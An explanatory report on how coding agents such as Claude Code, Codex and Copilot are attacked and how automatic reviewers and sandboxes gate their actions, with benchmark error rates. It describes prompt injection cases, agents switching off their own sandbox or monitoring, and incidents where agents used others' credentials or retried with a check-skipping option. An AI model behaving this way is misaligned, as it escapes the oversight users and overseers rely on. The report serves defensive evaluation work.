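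Ordinary code editors have the same problem. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-64811* (2026), a project's container settings could run code in JetBrains' IntelliJ IDEA before the user had trusted the project. Version 2026.2 fixed this.

In October 2026, two advisories described agents that used a project's MCP servers without an effective check. Cornelißen reports that Junie CLI, JetBrains' command-line agent, could run code through the server settings of an untrusted project until version 26.8.3. ZCode, an agent from the Chinese company Z.ai, connected to every server listed in a repository as soon as the user opened the repository. The advisory covers version 3.11.2.6792, and Cornelißen could not tell from it whether later versions fix the flaw. Cornelißen advises users not to use ZCode on unfamiliar repositories.

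JetBrains had already fixed a flaw that let a malicious project file make Junie run commands. MITRE's *CVE-2026-41153* (2026) dates that disclosure to April and lists versions from 252.549.29 as unaffected. Two disclosures in six months, involving different files, suggest that project content reaches an agent by routes its designers had not checked.

### Automated runs

Companies also run agents unattended, for instance to check each proposed change to a project. Claude Code's non-interactive mode never shows the trust dialog. It skips allow rules from an untrusted project but, as Cornelißen points out, loads the project's MCP servers without asking. Claude Code is stricter with background sessions. If a script tries to start one in an untrusted folder, the command stops with an error.

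Anthropic tells users to decide, before starting a non-interactive job in a stranger's repository, what that repository may run. The simplest choice is to have Claude Code ignore the project's settings and server definitions. Users can also turn off hooks, but they have to do so for that particular run, because the project's settings outrank their personal settings and can turn hooks back on. A team that relies on its project's hooks to block bad commands would lose that protection too, so it has to know which repositories it wrote itself.

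In April 2026, Google fixed a flaw of this kind in Gemini CLI with the maximum severity score of 10. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an outsider could get their own content loaded as Gemini's configuration and use it to run commands. The harness acted on the configuration before the sandbox started, so the sandbox could not stop those commands. The flaw affected Gemini CLI before version 0.39.1 and the companion tool that runs it automatically on GitHub.

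### Settings the agent must not change

An agent that can edit a project's settings can give itself new permissions, even if every setting was harmless when the developer trusted the project. In GitHub Copilot, a flaw tracked as CVE-2025-53773 meant that planted instructions could lead the agent to change the editor's settings so that its later actions ran without approval. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025, and that month's release introduced a prompt to the user before Copilot edits sensitive files.

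The same mistake appeared a year later in DeepSeek's coding agent. The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026) describes how an attacker's text could make the agent switch off its sandbox without the user's approval. Versions 0.1.2-alpha.2 and later fix the flaw.

Claude Code's list of protected paths is meant to prevent this. It covers Claude Code's own settings, editor settings, development container settings, MCP server definitions and the stored copy of an organisation's policy. If a settings file is a link to another file, the protection covers that file too. The list also includes folders from which the developer has loaded a plugin under development, because Claude Code reruns some of the plugin's code whenever it changes.

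The mode determines what happens when the agent tries to edit a protected path. In Manual mode, the developer gets a prompt, which may offer to allow all edits to the project's Claude folder for the rest of the session. This is convenient for a developer who has asked for help with configuration, but accepting also lets the agent edit the project's hooks and allow rules, which are in that folder. In auto mode, the automatic reviewer decides. The reviewer also has instructions to block the agent from typing into Claude Code's own interface, which would be another way for the agent to change its permissions.

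Users who find this too loose can start a restricted session, in which the reviewer can't approve edits to protected paths. The October 2026 setting that keeps file tools inside the working folders goes further. Anthropic says it also stops those tools from editing settings files in any permission mode, including bypass.

A project cannot change some settings. The environment variable that turns off Claude Code's last prompt before a dangerous deletion works only if the user sets it in the environment they launch the program from. Claude Code ignores it in any settings file. Cloud sessions also ignore a repository's request to start in bypass mode.

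Organisations can use managed settings to keep policy out of the repository. GitHub added a related control for Copilot in November 2026. According to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*, administrators can now require that skills, hooks, MCP servers and other additions come only from plugins. A company that does this has fewer sources to check, because a stray file in a repository can no longer add a hook, but it depends much more on the plugins being what it thinks they are.

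### Plugins and pinning

A plugin is a package that adds several abilities to an agent in one installation. For example, it might combine a skill, a set of written instructions for a task such as releasing software, with an MCP server that connects to the release system. Vendors once packaged plugins differently for each agent. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) announced a shared format, published on 6 August with Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft, OpenAI, the web company Vercel and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. Google joined as a core maintainer that day. A single package can now work in many products, so developers duplicate less work, but a bad package can presumably spread further too.

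A user who installs a plugin with a single click is trusting all of its components. Red Hat (2026) points out that every component of a Claude Code plugin has all the user's permissions and that none runs in a sandbox. A skill can invoke a command, which calls a script, which contacts an MCP server, and the user agreed to the installation without considering each of these steps.

Updates are also a problem. Without a fixed version, anyone who reinstalls a plugin gets whatever its repository contains at that moment. Red Hat warns that one malicious change left there reaches everyone who installs the plugin afterwards. Even an honest author may lose control of the repository. *Plugin4Shell*, a September 2026 report by the security company AIR, cites an earlier finding that 925 hijacked skills affected 134,000 agents.

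Marketplaces pin plugins to versions that someone has reviewed. They record each reviewed version's commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies that exact snapshot of the code. The agent should then install only that snapshot, even if the repository later changes. This is a stronger guarantee than workspace trust, where the user's decision to trust a folder still applies after its contents change.

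### Plugin4Shell

On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed that four major coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini CLI) requested the pinned version of a plugin but never verified that the version they installed was the one somebody had reviewed. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could substitute different code, and the agent would still report a clean installation at the pinned version. AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell. It says the victim only needs to have the plugin installed, because the agent can fetch the substituted code automatically.

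Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, gives the vendors' responses as they stood four days later:

| Agent | Response by 21 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix released |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring the product |

The fix is a small check in the agent, which compares the plugin it fetched with the pinned hash and stops if they don't match. AIR argues that marketplaces can't fix the flaw themselves, because the agent fetches the plugin. Marketplaces can reduce some of the risk by restricting where plugins may be hosted, but this doesn't help with Gemini CLI's version of the flaw.

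AIR had a commercial reason to make the problem sound large, because it sells its own plugin marketplace and filter and says in its report that customers using them were unaffected. It also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the agent ecosystem, which is hard to reconcile with its own account of hijacked skills. The flaw itself still looks real, since Anthropic and OpenAI both shipped fixes. An attacker needed control of a plugin's repository, which most strangers would not have, but pinning is meant to protect users in that situation. A company that had reviewed and pinned every plugin was no safer against this attack than one that had done neither.

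With the check in place, pinning guarantees that the code is what somebody reviewed, but not that the review was good. A pinned plugin can also connect to an MCP server on somebody else's computer, and that person can change what the server does without changing the plugin or its hash.

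## Automatic reviewers that approve or block actions

Permission rules, sandboxes and trust settings leave many actions undecided, and people tend to approve those without much thought. Several vendors now have a second model decide instead. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who built his own version, a hook that sent each pending action to a small model. The hook approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and forwarded anything sensitive to a person. The engineer shelved the hook when Anthropic released auto mode.

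An automatic reviewer can approve actions it should block, or block actions that were authorised. Its miss rate is the number of wrongly approved actions as a share of all the actions it should block. Its false-block rate is the share of authorised actions that it blocks. A reviewer that approves ten of 100 dangerous actions has a miss rate of 10%, however many harmless actions it also handles. Vendors therefore measure the two rates on separate sets of actions. Either rate means little alone, because a stricter reviewer usually blocks more dangerous actions and more authorised ones.

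### Which actions auto mode reviews

Claude Code sends the reviewer only the actions that its other checks have not already allowed or blocked. In the earlier job, a narrow allow rule lets the tests run, and edits to the login file skip review because the file is inside the project, so the push is the first action to reach the reviewer. Most other shell commands also go to the reviewer, as do web requests, calls to connected tools, writes outside the project and the launch of a subagent (a second agent that takes on part of the job).

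Some actions, including edits to protected paths and sandboxed commands that request network access, go to the reviewer even when an allow rule matches them. Others go to the user. For example, Claude Code prompts the user the first time one of its file tools tries to read something outside the working folders, and the user can block all such reads from then on.

Commands that match an allow rule skip the reviewer, and even a narrow rule can let through a destructive option that its author didn't foresee. Anthropic offers a setting that suspends every shell allow rule while auto mode is on. The reviewer then checks nearly all shell commands, and each command has to wait for a decision. Tool calls can also go unreviewed in a feature called Code Mode, where the agent writes a program that makes several of them. The reviewer checks the program once, before it starts, but doesn't check the individual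 calls.

Anthropic instructs the reviewer to judge an action by its real effect. When the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer therefore checks the script's contents as well as the command. Without this check, skipping project edits would be a serious weakness. The reviewer has the script's contents because the agent wrote them in a tool call. It normally has much less information about a program that was already in the project.

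### What the reviewer reads

Claude Code sends its reviewer the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups such as file reads. It first removes the agent's prose and all tool output.

It removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. For example, an agent about to delete a branch might write that the branch is its own, and a reviewer that read this might approve the deletion. It also removes tool results because they may contain planted instructions. If a file tricks the agent into sending the project's passwords to a stranger, the reviewer never reads the file, but it can still see that the agent is sending out passwords and that the user never asked for this.

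The drawback is that the reviewer can't check facts the agent learned while working. If the agent cancels a job by its number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

Anthropic also tested the reviewer with other combinations of inputs. When it also read the agent's prose and the tool results, it did worse on a set of real overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript gave the agent's account more influence. When it read only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had clearly requested. Anthropic doesn't give figures for either version.

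Since then, Anthropic has restored a few of the facts given to the reviewer, but the software supplies them instead of the agent. Before a command that could discard unsaved work runs, Claude Code checks whether there is any and passes the result to the reviewer. The reviewer's side also checks whether a push would go to a public, private or trusted repository. Companies can add their own facts through a hook.

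### Two stages and a written policy

The review has a fast stage and a slow one. In the fast stage, the model is told to err on the side of blocking and answers only yes or no. If it doesn't flag the action, the action runs. If it does, the model gets the same text again with a different final instruction, to reason carefully before deciding. Most actions need only the first stage, and the server can reuse most of the work from that stage in the second.

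The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage flagged. Adding it reduces false blocks, but it can't catch actions that the first stage missed, and it raises the miss rate if it wrongly clears a flagged action.

Both stages apply a policy written in ordinary English. In March 2026 it had more than twenty rules for blocking actions, which covered destroying or leaking data, weakening security settings, misplaced trust in outside code, and changes that skip review or affect other people's work. The current list is much longer and very specific, with rules against switching off a test that guards a login system, merging code that no person has approved, and launching another agent without safeguards.

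Four levels of rules determine the outcome:

| Level | Effect | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard block | Blocks the action, for example sending secrets to an outsider | Nothing in auto mode; the user must switch modes or run the action themselves |
| Soft block | Blocks the action, for example overwriting shared history | An exception or an explicit request from the user |
| Exception | Permits a routine action that a soft block would stop | A hard block |
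| Explicit request | Permits the exact action that the user described | A hard block |

By default, the reviewer trusts only the working folder and the shared repositories connected to it when the session started. A company can describe its other servers and storage in prose, as it would for a new engineer. Users can also add restrictions. Vorwerck describes an engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, who set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, such as emails.

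A developer can add an exception that cancels an organisation's soft block, so Anthropic tells organisations to use an ordinary deny rule for anything that must never happen. If a new list of hard blocks omits the placeholder for the defaults, the built-in rule against data theft is lost. A repository can't change the lists through its settings files.

### Screening tool results

The agent has to read tool results, which the reviewer doesn't see, so a separate check on Anthropic's servers scans files, web pages and command output first. If something looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, the check leaves the text in place and adds a warning to treat it with suspicion and return to what the user asked for.

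An attacker therefore has to get past the scan or get the agent to ignore the scan's warning, and then produce an action that the reviewer will approve. Anthropic argues that this is much harder than beating either defence alone. How much harder depends on whether the same attacks tend to beat both, which the March figures don't measure.

Subagents need extra checks because their instructions come from the main agent but take the place of the user's messages in the subagent's transcript, so any task looks authorised. The reviewer checks the task before the subagent starts, its actions as it works, and the finished work before the main agent reads the report. If the final review finds a problem, Claude Code still delivers the report, with a warning.

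### What follows a refusal

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason, which in most sessions is only the name of the rule. The agent then looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. In one case inside Anthropic, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude then tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The reviewer blocked this, and the user decided what to do next.

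After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This is meant to stop an agent from trying variations of an action until the reviewer mistakenly approves one. In March, an unattended run ended at this point because there was nobody to ask. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action in an unattended run still doesn't run, but the agent continues. A single false alarm no longer ends a long job, but a misbehaving agent also gets more attempts.

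Users can open a list of blocked actions and let the agent retry one. If the review produces no answer, Claude Code blocks the action, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe principle.

### Codex reviews only at the sandbox boundary

Codex's automatic reviewer has fewer decisions to make because the sandbox already allows most actions, and those run without review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as a change of reviewer that gives the agent no new permissions. When the agent needs to go beyond the sandbox's limits, another Codex agent answers the approval request instead of the user. These requests include blocked network connections, edits outside the writable folders, commands that need to run outside the sandbox, and calls to connected tools that require approval.

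In the login job, only the push would reach the reviewer. OpenAI warns that broad permission rules, such as one allowing every Python command, can remove the boundary where the reviewer is supposed to check actions.

OpenAI made nearly the opposite choice from Anthropic about what the reviewer reads. Codex's reviewer, Auto-review, gets a shortened transcript that includes the user's messages, the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also do read-only lookups, though it rarely does. It can therefore check that a job number came from a search, which Anthropic's reviewer can't, but it may also read a misleading explanation from the agent or a planted instruction. Trębacz and colleagues found during adversarial testing that Auto-review could be misled into approving commands, and said that OpenAI was working on fixes.

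At launch, the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking with a low reasoning setting. In OpenAI's tests, stronger models were better at spotting risk and working out what the user wanted, so the company presumably chose this one to save time or money.

After a refusal, Codex instructs the agent not to seek the same result by another route. It ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. Codex's limits differ most from Claude Code's in long sessions. If the reviewer denied one request in every ten, spread evenly, Claude Code would stop to ask the user after 200 reviews, while Codex would never reach its limit.

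A user can override a denial in Codex, but the permission covers only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer can still deny that retry. OpenAI also distinguishes timeouts from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't mean the action was unsafe.

GitHub Copilot uses a more cautious version of the idea, in which a model approves requests it classifies as clearly safe and sends all others to the user (GitHub, 2026). The model can't refuse an action, so when it wrongly flags a safe one, the user gets an unnecessary prompt and the agent doesn't have to work around a refusal. But people still make the difficult decisions, with the same habits that made vendors want a reviewer.

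### What the first tests found

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions in March 2026. It measured false blocks on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees, and misses on 52 real overeager actions from employees' sessions and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| Test set | Error measured | After the fast stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions | False blocks | About 850 (8.5%) | About 40 (0.4%) |
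| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | About 9 (17%) |
| 1,000 artificial data leaks | Misses | About 18 (1.8%) | About 57 (5.7%) |

The slow stage cleared about 810 of the 850 false flags, or 95%, but it also approved about 39 data leaks that the fast stage had caught. This trade-off is good for a user whose work would otherwise stop 850 times. It is worse when the agent takes overeager actions, for which the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic found that in most of these misses, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

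The 17% is the most realistic of the miss rates because these actions came from real work, and Anthropic called it "the honest number." It is also imprecise, since nine misses in 52 actions give a standard 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. The set leaves out any actions that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected it from sessions where an employee had refused an action or somebody had flagged one later.

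The false-block rate is also uncertain, because counting all 40 blocks as mistakes assumes that the employees' ordinary traffic contained nothing dangerous. Employees of an AI company may also do different work from most users, and their reviewer may have more or less information about their systems than other users' reviewers do.

OpenAI's figures show how much the sandbox reduces the reviewer's work. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative set of 10,000 actions from internal use:

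| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer denied | 7 |
| Agent found a safer way after a denial | 4 |
| Agent stopped and asked the user after a denial | 3 |

Auto-review interrupted a person for only three of the 720 requests, all of which would have caused an interruption in manual mode. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement that sessions stop for a person roughly 200 times less often with Auto-review.

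OpenAI also tested the reviewer on real requests that users had approved. The reviewer approved 99.1% of them, so its false-block rate was about 0.9% if users were right to approve every request. Some users had probably approved requests without reading them, so a few of the reviewer's denials may have been correct.

For dangerous actions, OpenAI reports recall, which is the share that the reviewer catches. The miss rate is the remainder.

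| OpenAI's test | Recall | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial overeager actions | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Prompt injection: running outside code, stealing secrets or uploading data | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Prompt injection, with destructive deletions and data tampering added | 90.2% | 9.8% |
| Hard version of MonitoringBench, a set of whole agent runs | 96.1% | 3.9% |

The two injection results are far apart. OpenAI puts the lower one in a footnote and explains that the reviewer mostly allowed the additional cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that the researchers often agreed. If so, some of them arguably didn't belong in a test of dangerous actions. But the 99.3% figure leaves out destructive deletions, and a reader who saw only that figure would wrongly think the reviewer caught nearly every injection attack.

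MonitoringBench is more lenient than the others because the reviewer passes if it would reject at least one action in a run. In real use, it might reject an action only after an earlier one had done the damage.

Anthropic's 17% and OpenAI's 9.7% come from different tests, so we can't conclude from them that Codex has the better reviewer. Anthropic used a small set of real cases, OpenAI used artificial ones, and neither company ran its reviewer on the other's set. OpenAI's figure also covers only the decision to approve or deny, so it doesn't count harmful actions that the sandbox allows without review.

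### Why most blocks can be false alarms

The share of blocks that are correct depends heavily on how often the agent attempts something dangerous, so a false-block rate of 0.4% doesn't mean that 99.6% of blocks are correct. Neither company publishes how often the agent attempts dangerous actions.

Suppose a reviewer has Anthropic's March error rates, missing 17% of dangerous actions and blocking 0.4% of harmless ones. If an agent proposes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, the reviewer blocks about eight of the dangerous actions and about 40 of the 9,990 harmless ones. About 83% of those 48 blocks are false alarms.

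In general, if p is the share of actions that are dangerous, m the miss rate and f the false-block rate, then the share of blocks that are false alarms is f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + (1 − m)p]. The same two error rates give very different results as p changes:

| Assumed dangerous actions in 10,000 | Dangerous actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are false alarms |
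|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 32% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 | 83% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 98% |

About one action in 200 would have to be dangerous for half the blocks to be correct. As models improve and attempt fewer dangerous actions, a larger share of blocks will be false alarms, even if the reviewer is as accurate as before. Users may then learn to override the reviewer by habit, as they learned to click through permission prompts.

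This also makes it hard to judge a reviewer by how often it blocks actions. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, had at least one denial, and treats this as evidence that the reviewer was "doing real work". But if sessions averaged about 26 actions, a false-block rate of 0.4% would produce the same figure without any dangerous actions. A Gusto engineer said the blocks he saw made sense, which is better evidence, though it comes from only one person.

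### Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs

Anthropic later brought in two outside companies. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran a two-week pilot in which it inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered data theft, threats related to AI safety, and a broad range of other failures. Apollo showed Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the repository and rules for handling data.

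Apollo then retested the reviewer on attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. The reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The miss rate over all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but that includes attacks Anthropic had seen, so the retest on unseen ones is more convincing. Anthropic doesn't state the reviewer's version, the number of attacks or how the false-block rate changed. The false-block rate matters because a reviewer can miss fewer attacks by blocking more actions.

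Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code with Codex. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. In every scenario, a successful attack would cause harm such as data theft or financial fraud. The testers used Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, the latest public versions on 17 July 2026.

| Model and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
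| Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% |

These results are weak evidence of auto mode's effectiveness, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack even in bypass mode, which has no reviewer. If that 0.09% average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing left to catch. Anthropic advises readers to treat the results as measuring the models more than the complete products.

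The test shows a larger difference for Codex. Of 720 attacks, about 137 succeeded with full access and 42 with Auto-review, a fall of about 69%. Full access also removes the sandbox, so the reviewer may account for only part of the fall. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic notes that the new version could change the results.

The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, so they didn't tailor them to any model in the comparison. They gave both products the same browser connection, which left out the protections in each company's own browser extension. The ten runs of each scenario also resemble each other. If all 720 runs were independent, zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. If the ten runs of each scenario always ended the same way, there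 would be only 72 independent results, and the limit would be about 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones tested.

Simon Willison wrote that he "would love to believe" Anthropic had solved the problem. Three weeks later, he reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode, which Rehberger said worked 80% of the time.

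### AI Now's objection

In July 2026, the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, demonstrated a failure in both products. Researchers asked the agents to check untrusted code for security problems. Planted instructions led the agents to run a harmful program, which the automatic reviewers approved. ITPro's *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity could be turned against* names the models tested as Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Sonnet 5 had a perfect score in the Trajectory Labs test, but its resistance there apparently didn't extend to this kind of work.

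AI Now considers this a design weakness. Like David C, it argues that language models can't reliably separate instructions from data, and it believes no change to the model will fix this. A reviewer that is also a language model might therefore fail for the same reason as the agent. Anthropic tried to avoid this by withholding tool results from its reviewer, while OpenAI's reviewer can read them. The demonstration succeeded against both, which suggests that controlling what the reviewer reads isn't enough.

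AI Now advises against using any agent that reads untrusted data and can run arbitrary code, which would rule out nearly all coding agents. It doesn't think human approval would solve the problem either, because people get tired of prompts. A proof of concept shows that an attack is possible but not how often it would work, so it can't establish that automatic review is worse than the alternatives.

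The vendors accept much of the premise. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". Trębacz and colleagues don't expect systems like Auto-review to ever provide firm guarantees. They add that Auto-review isn't meant to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox. Anthropic is somewhat more hopeful about stopping such a model, because its reviewer ignores the agent's explanations and could still block a harmful action if the action broke a rule.

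Anthropic and AI Now disagree about whether imperfect protection is good enough to use. The answer depends on what the user would do otherwise. Someone who would have turned off every check is safer with a reviewer that misses 17% of overeager actions. Anthropic concedes that for someone who carefully approves each action by hand, auto mode is "arguably a regression". AI Now's warning is most persuasive for the task it tested, inspecting suspicious code, because the user already has reason to expect an attack. Running the agent on an isolated machine with no passwords on it would limit the damage in that case, even if the reviewer approved everything.

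One Gusto engineer uses auto mode for most work, but when a session can change production systems, he turns it off and checks the agent's tool calls himself.

### From opt-in to default

Auto mode began as an opt-in feature. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it on 24 March 2026 as a research preview for Team customers, with access for Enterprise and API customers to follow within days. OpenAI released Auto-review in Codex about a month later, and by the end of April it accounted for most of the company's internal token use in the Codex desktop app.

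On 14 August, less than five months after the preview, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. The company also stopped charging those customers for the reviewer's tokens. Enterprise and API customers still had to opt in, so that administrators had time to examine the change.

Later versions of Claude Code removed that difference. As of late November 2026, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode by default on every plan and cloud provider, from version 2.1.283 onwards. In late October, Anthropic also began making auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team customers.

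The change still doesn't apply to everyone. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for American health privacy law start in Manual mode, and so do sessions whose model doesn't support auto mode. Users who had already chosen another default keep it, although Claude Code may prompt them once about switching. Since version 2.1.302, unattended runs with no chosen mode also start in Manual. Nobody is present to approve actions in these runs, so Claude Code blocks any action that needs approval unless the owner has arranged for something else to approve it.

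OpenAI has kept a person as the default reviewer and offers Auto-review as an alternative. In the ChatGPT desktop app, users must enable Auto-review in the settings before it appears among the permission choices. GitHub made its version generally available on 26 October, also as an opt-in mode.

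## Working out what a request authorises

The authorisation scope of a request is the set of objects the agent may act on and operations it may perform. Both the agent and the automatic reviewer that checks it have to work out this scope from a few words of English. A request like "Clean up old branches" states a goal but leaves most of the scope unstated, including how old a branch has to be, whose branches the user means, and whether branches on the shared server count.

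### Incidents at Anthropic

Several examples from Anthropic's incident log began with an incomplete request. One agent asked to clean up branches issued a delete command for branches on the shared server. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have been somebody else's. A third agent hit a login error and searched the machine for other credentials it could use. When a safety check stopped a fourth agent from releasing some software, it tried again with an option that skipped the check.

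A more precise request would probably have prevented the first two incidents, because the user could have named the branches or the job. The other two are harder to prevent this way because the goal was clear enough, but the agent chose a means that the user hadn't approved. Few people think to add "and don't use anyone else's password" when they ask for a bug fix.

Auto mode's instructions tell the reviewer to treat anything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. The reviewer still missed 17% of the real overeager actions in Anthropic's March test, usually because it recognised the danger but interpreted the user's earlier words as consent. For example, it took a user's request to "Clean up the PR" (a pull request) to cover a force push, which overwrites the history on the shared server. In other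 cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as covering the new one.

Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm. The pull request example suggests why. Tidying up a pull request's history often requires a force push, so a reviewer that never accepted such a request as consent would block some users from getting what they asked for.

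ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two OpenAI agents that took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

### AmPermBench

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode on ambiguous requests. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files.

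The requests vary in directness, precision about the target, and the risk of the environment. Directness has four levels, from a plain order to a remark that something "could use attention". Precision also has four levels. For job cancellation, the most precise request names one job, the next gives a ticket number, the third gives a range of tickets, and the last gives the same range but drops the word "my". The environment is either low-risk or one where mistakes matter more. Combining these levels gives 32 versions of each of the four tasks.

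Each request has a reference answer that lists the objects the agent may change and those it must leave alone. The researchers ran the requests on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in auto mode, using isolated containers with simulated tools. A stronger Claude model then compared the agent's 253 changes with the reference answers. A person checked 50 of its judgments and agreed with 44.

| Actions counted | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
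|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that reached the reviewer | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |

The two rows differ because auto mode doesn't review edits to files inside the project. The test projects contained files that listed the jobs, services and stored objects. When the agent couldn't find the proper tool for deleting an object, it often edited the list instead. This happened most in the file-deletion task, where auto mode allowed 78 of 84 out-of-scope actions. The result is partly a product of the simulation, since editing a list in a project wouldn't normally delete anything from real cloud storage. But many teams control their servers through project files that other software applies automatically, and the gap would matter for them.

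Auto mode helped only slightly overall. The agent finished 32.8% of the tasks without touching anything forbidden, compared with 29.7% in bypass mode.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their miss rates with Anthropic's 17%. They deliberately placed permitted and forbidden objects next to each other, whereas Anthropic collected mistakes from ordinary work.

The reference answers are a bigger problem. Ji and colleagues say these answers mechanically apply the limits in each request, but for job cancellation, the permitted jobs are the same whether or not the request includes the word "my". Someone who asks an agent to cancel "the stale jobs" for a range of tickets could well mean everyone's jobs, and the benchmark would mark the agent wrong for cancelling a colleague's.

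### Checking the same actions with the rule stated

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (November 2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested how much of the problem comes from such unstated rules. They ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 372 cases each: the 128 AmPermBench requests and 244 prompt injection cases from AgentDojo, an older benchmark. They recorded each action that an agent submitted to its automatic reviewer, along with the reviewer's decision.

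The action labels came from the reference answers, so they didn't depend on a model's opinion. An action was labelled authorised if every object it named was on the permitted list, and out of scope otherwise. This makes the labels reproducible, but they cover only which objects an action affects, so deleting a permitted file with a stolen password would be labelled authorised.

All the out-of-scope actions came from the ordinary maintenance requests, so the study doesn't measure how well the reviewers stop prompt injection. On the maintenance requests, the reviewers made these errors:

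| Agent | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Codex and Qwen Code blocked a smaller share of the out-of-scope actions than of the authorised ones. Claude Code did slightly better, blocking 46% of the out-of-scope actions and 37% of the authorised ones. None of the three differences was statistically significant, so the study found no good evidence that any of the reviewers could distinguish out-of-scope actions from authorised ones.

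The miss rates can't be used to rank the products, because each reviewer judged only its own agent's actions. Claude Code's agent proposed only 24 out-of-scope actions, far fewer than Codex's, so the miss rate for its reviewer is imprecise. Decisions also varied between attempts. When the researchers sent the same 24 actions to Claude Code's reviewer in two later rounds, it missed 10 in the first and 16 in the second.

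The wording of the request affected the agents as well as the reviewers. When a request named its target, the agents almost never proposed an out-of-scope action. When a request gave a range of tickets without the word "my", Codex proposed an out-of-scope action in 75% of requests, and Claude Code and Qwen Code each did so in 31%.

### Stronger models and more context

Yang and colleagues then resubmitted the recorded actions without running them, changing one condition at a time. They first replaced each reviewer's model with a stronger one from the same company. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer at the second stage of every review, which counts as a block. False blocks on the 224 authorised actions from the injection cases rose from 23 to 134.

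To compare models more fairly, the researchers built a common reviewer based on Qwen Code's and ran it with nine models in ten configurations. The configuration that best separated authorised actions from out-of-scope ones still missed 29% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked 30% of the authorised ones.

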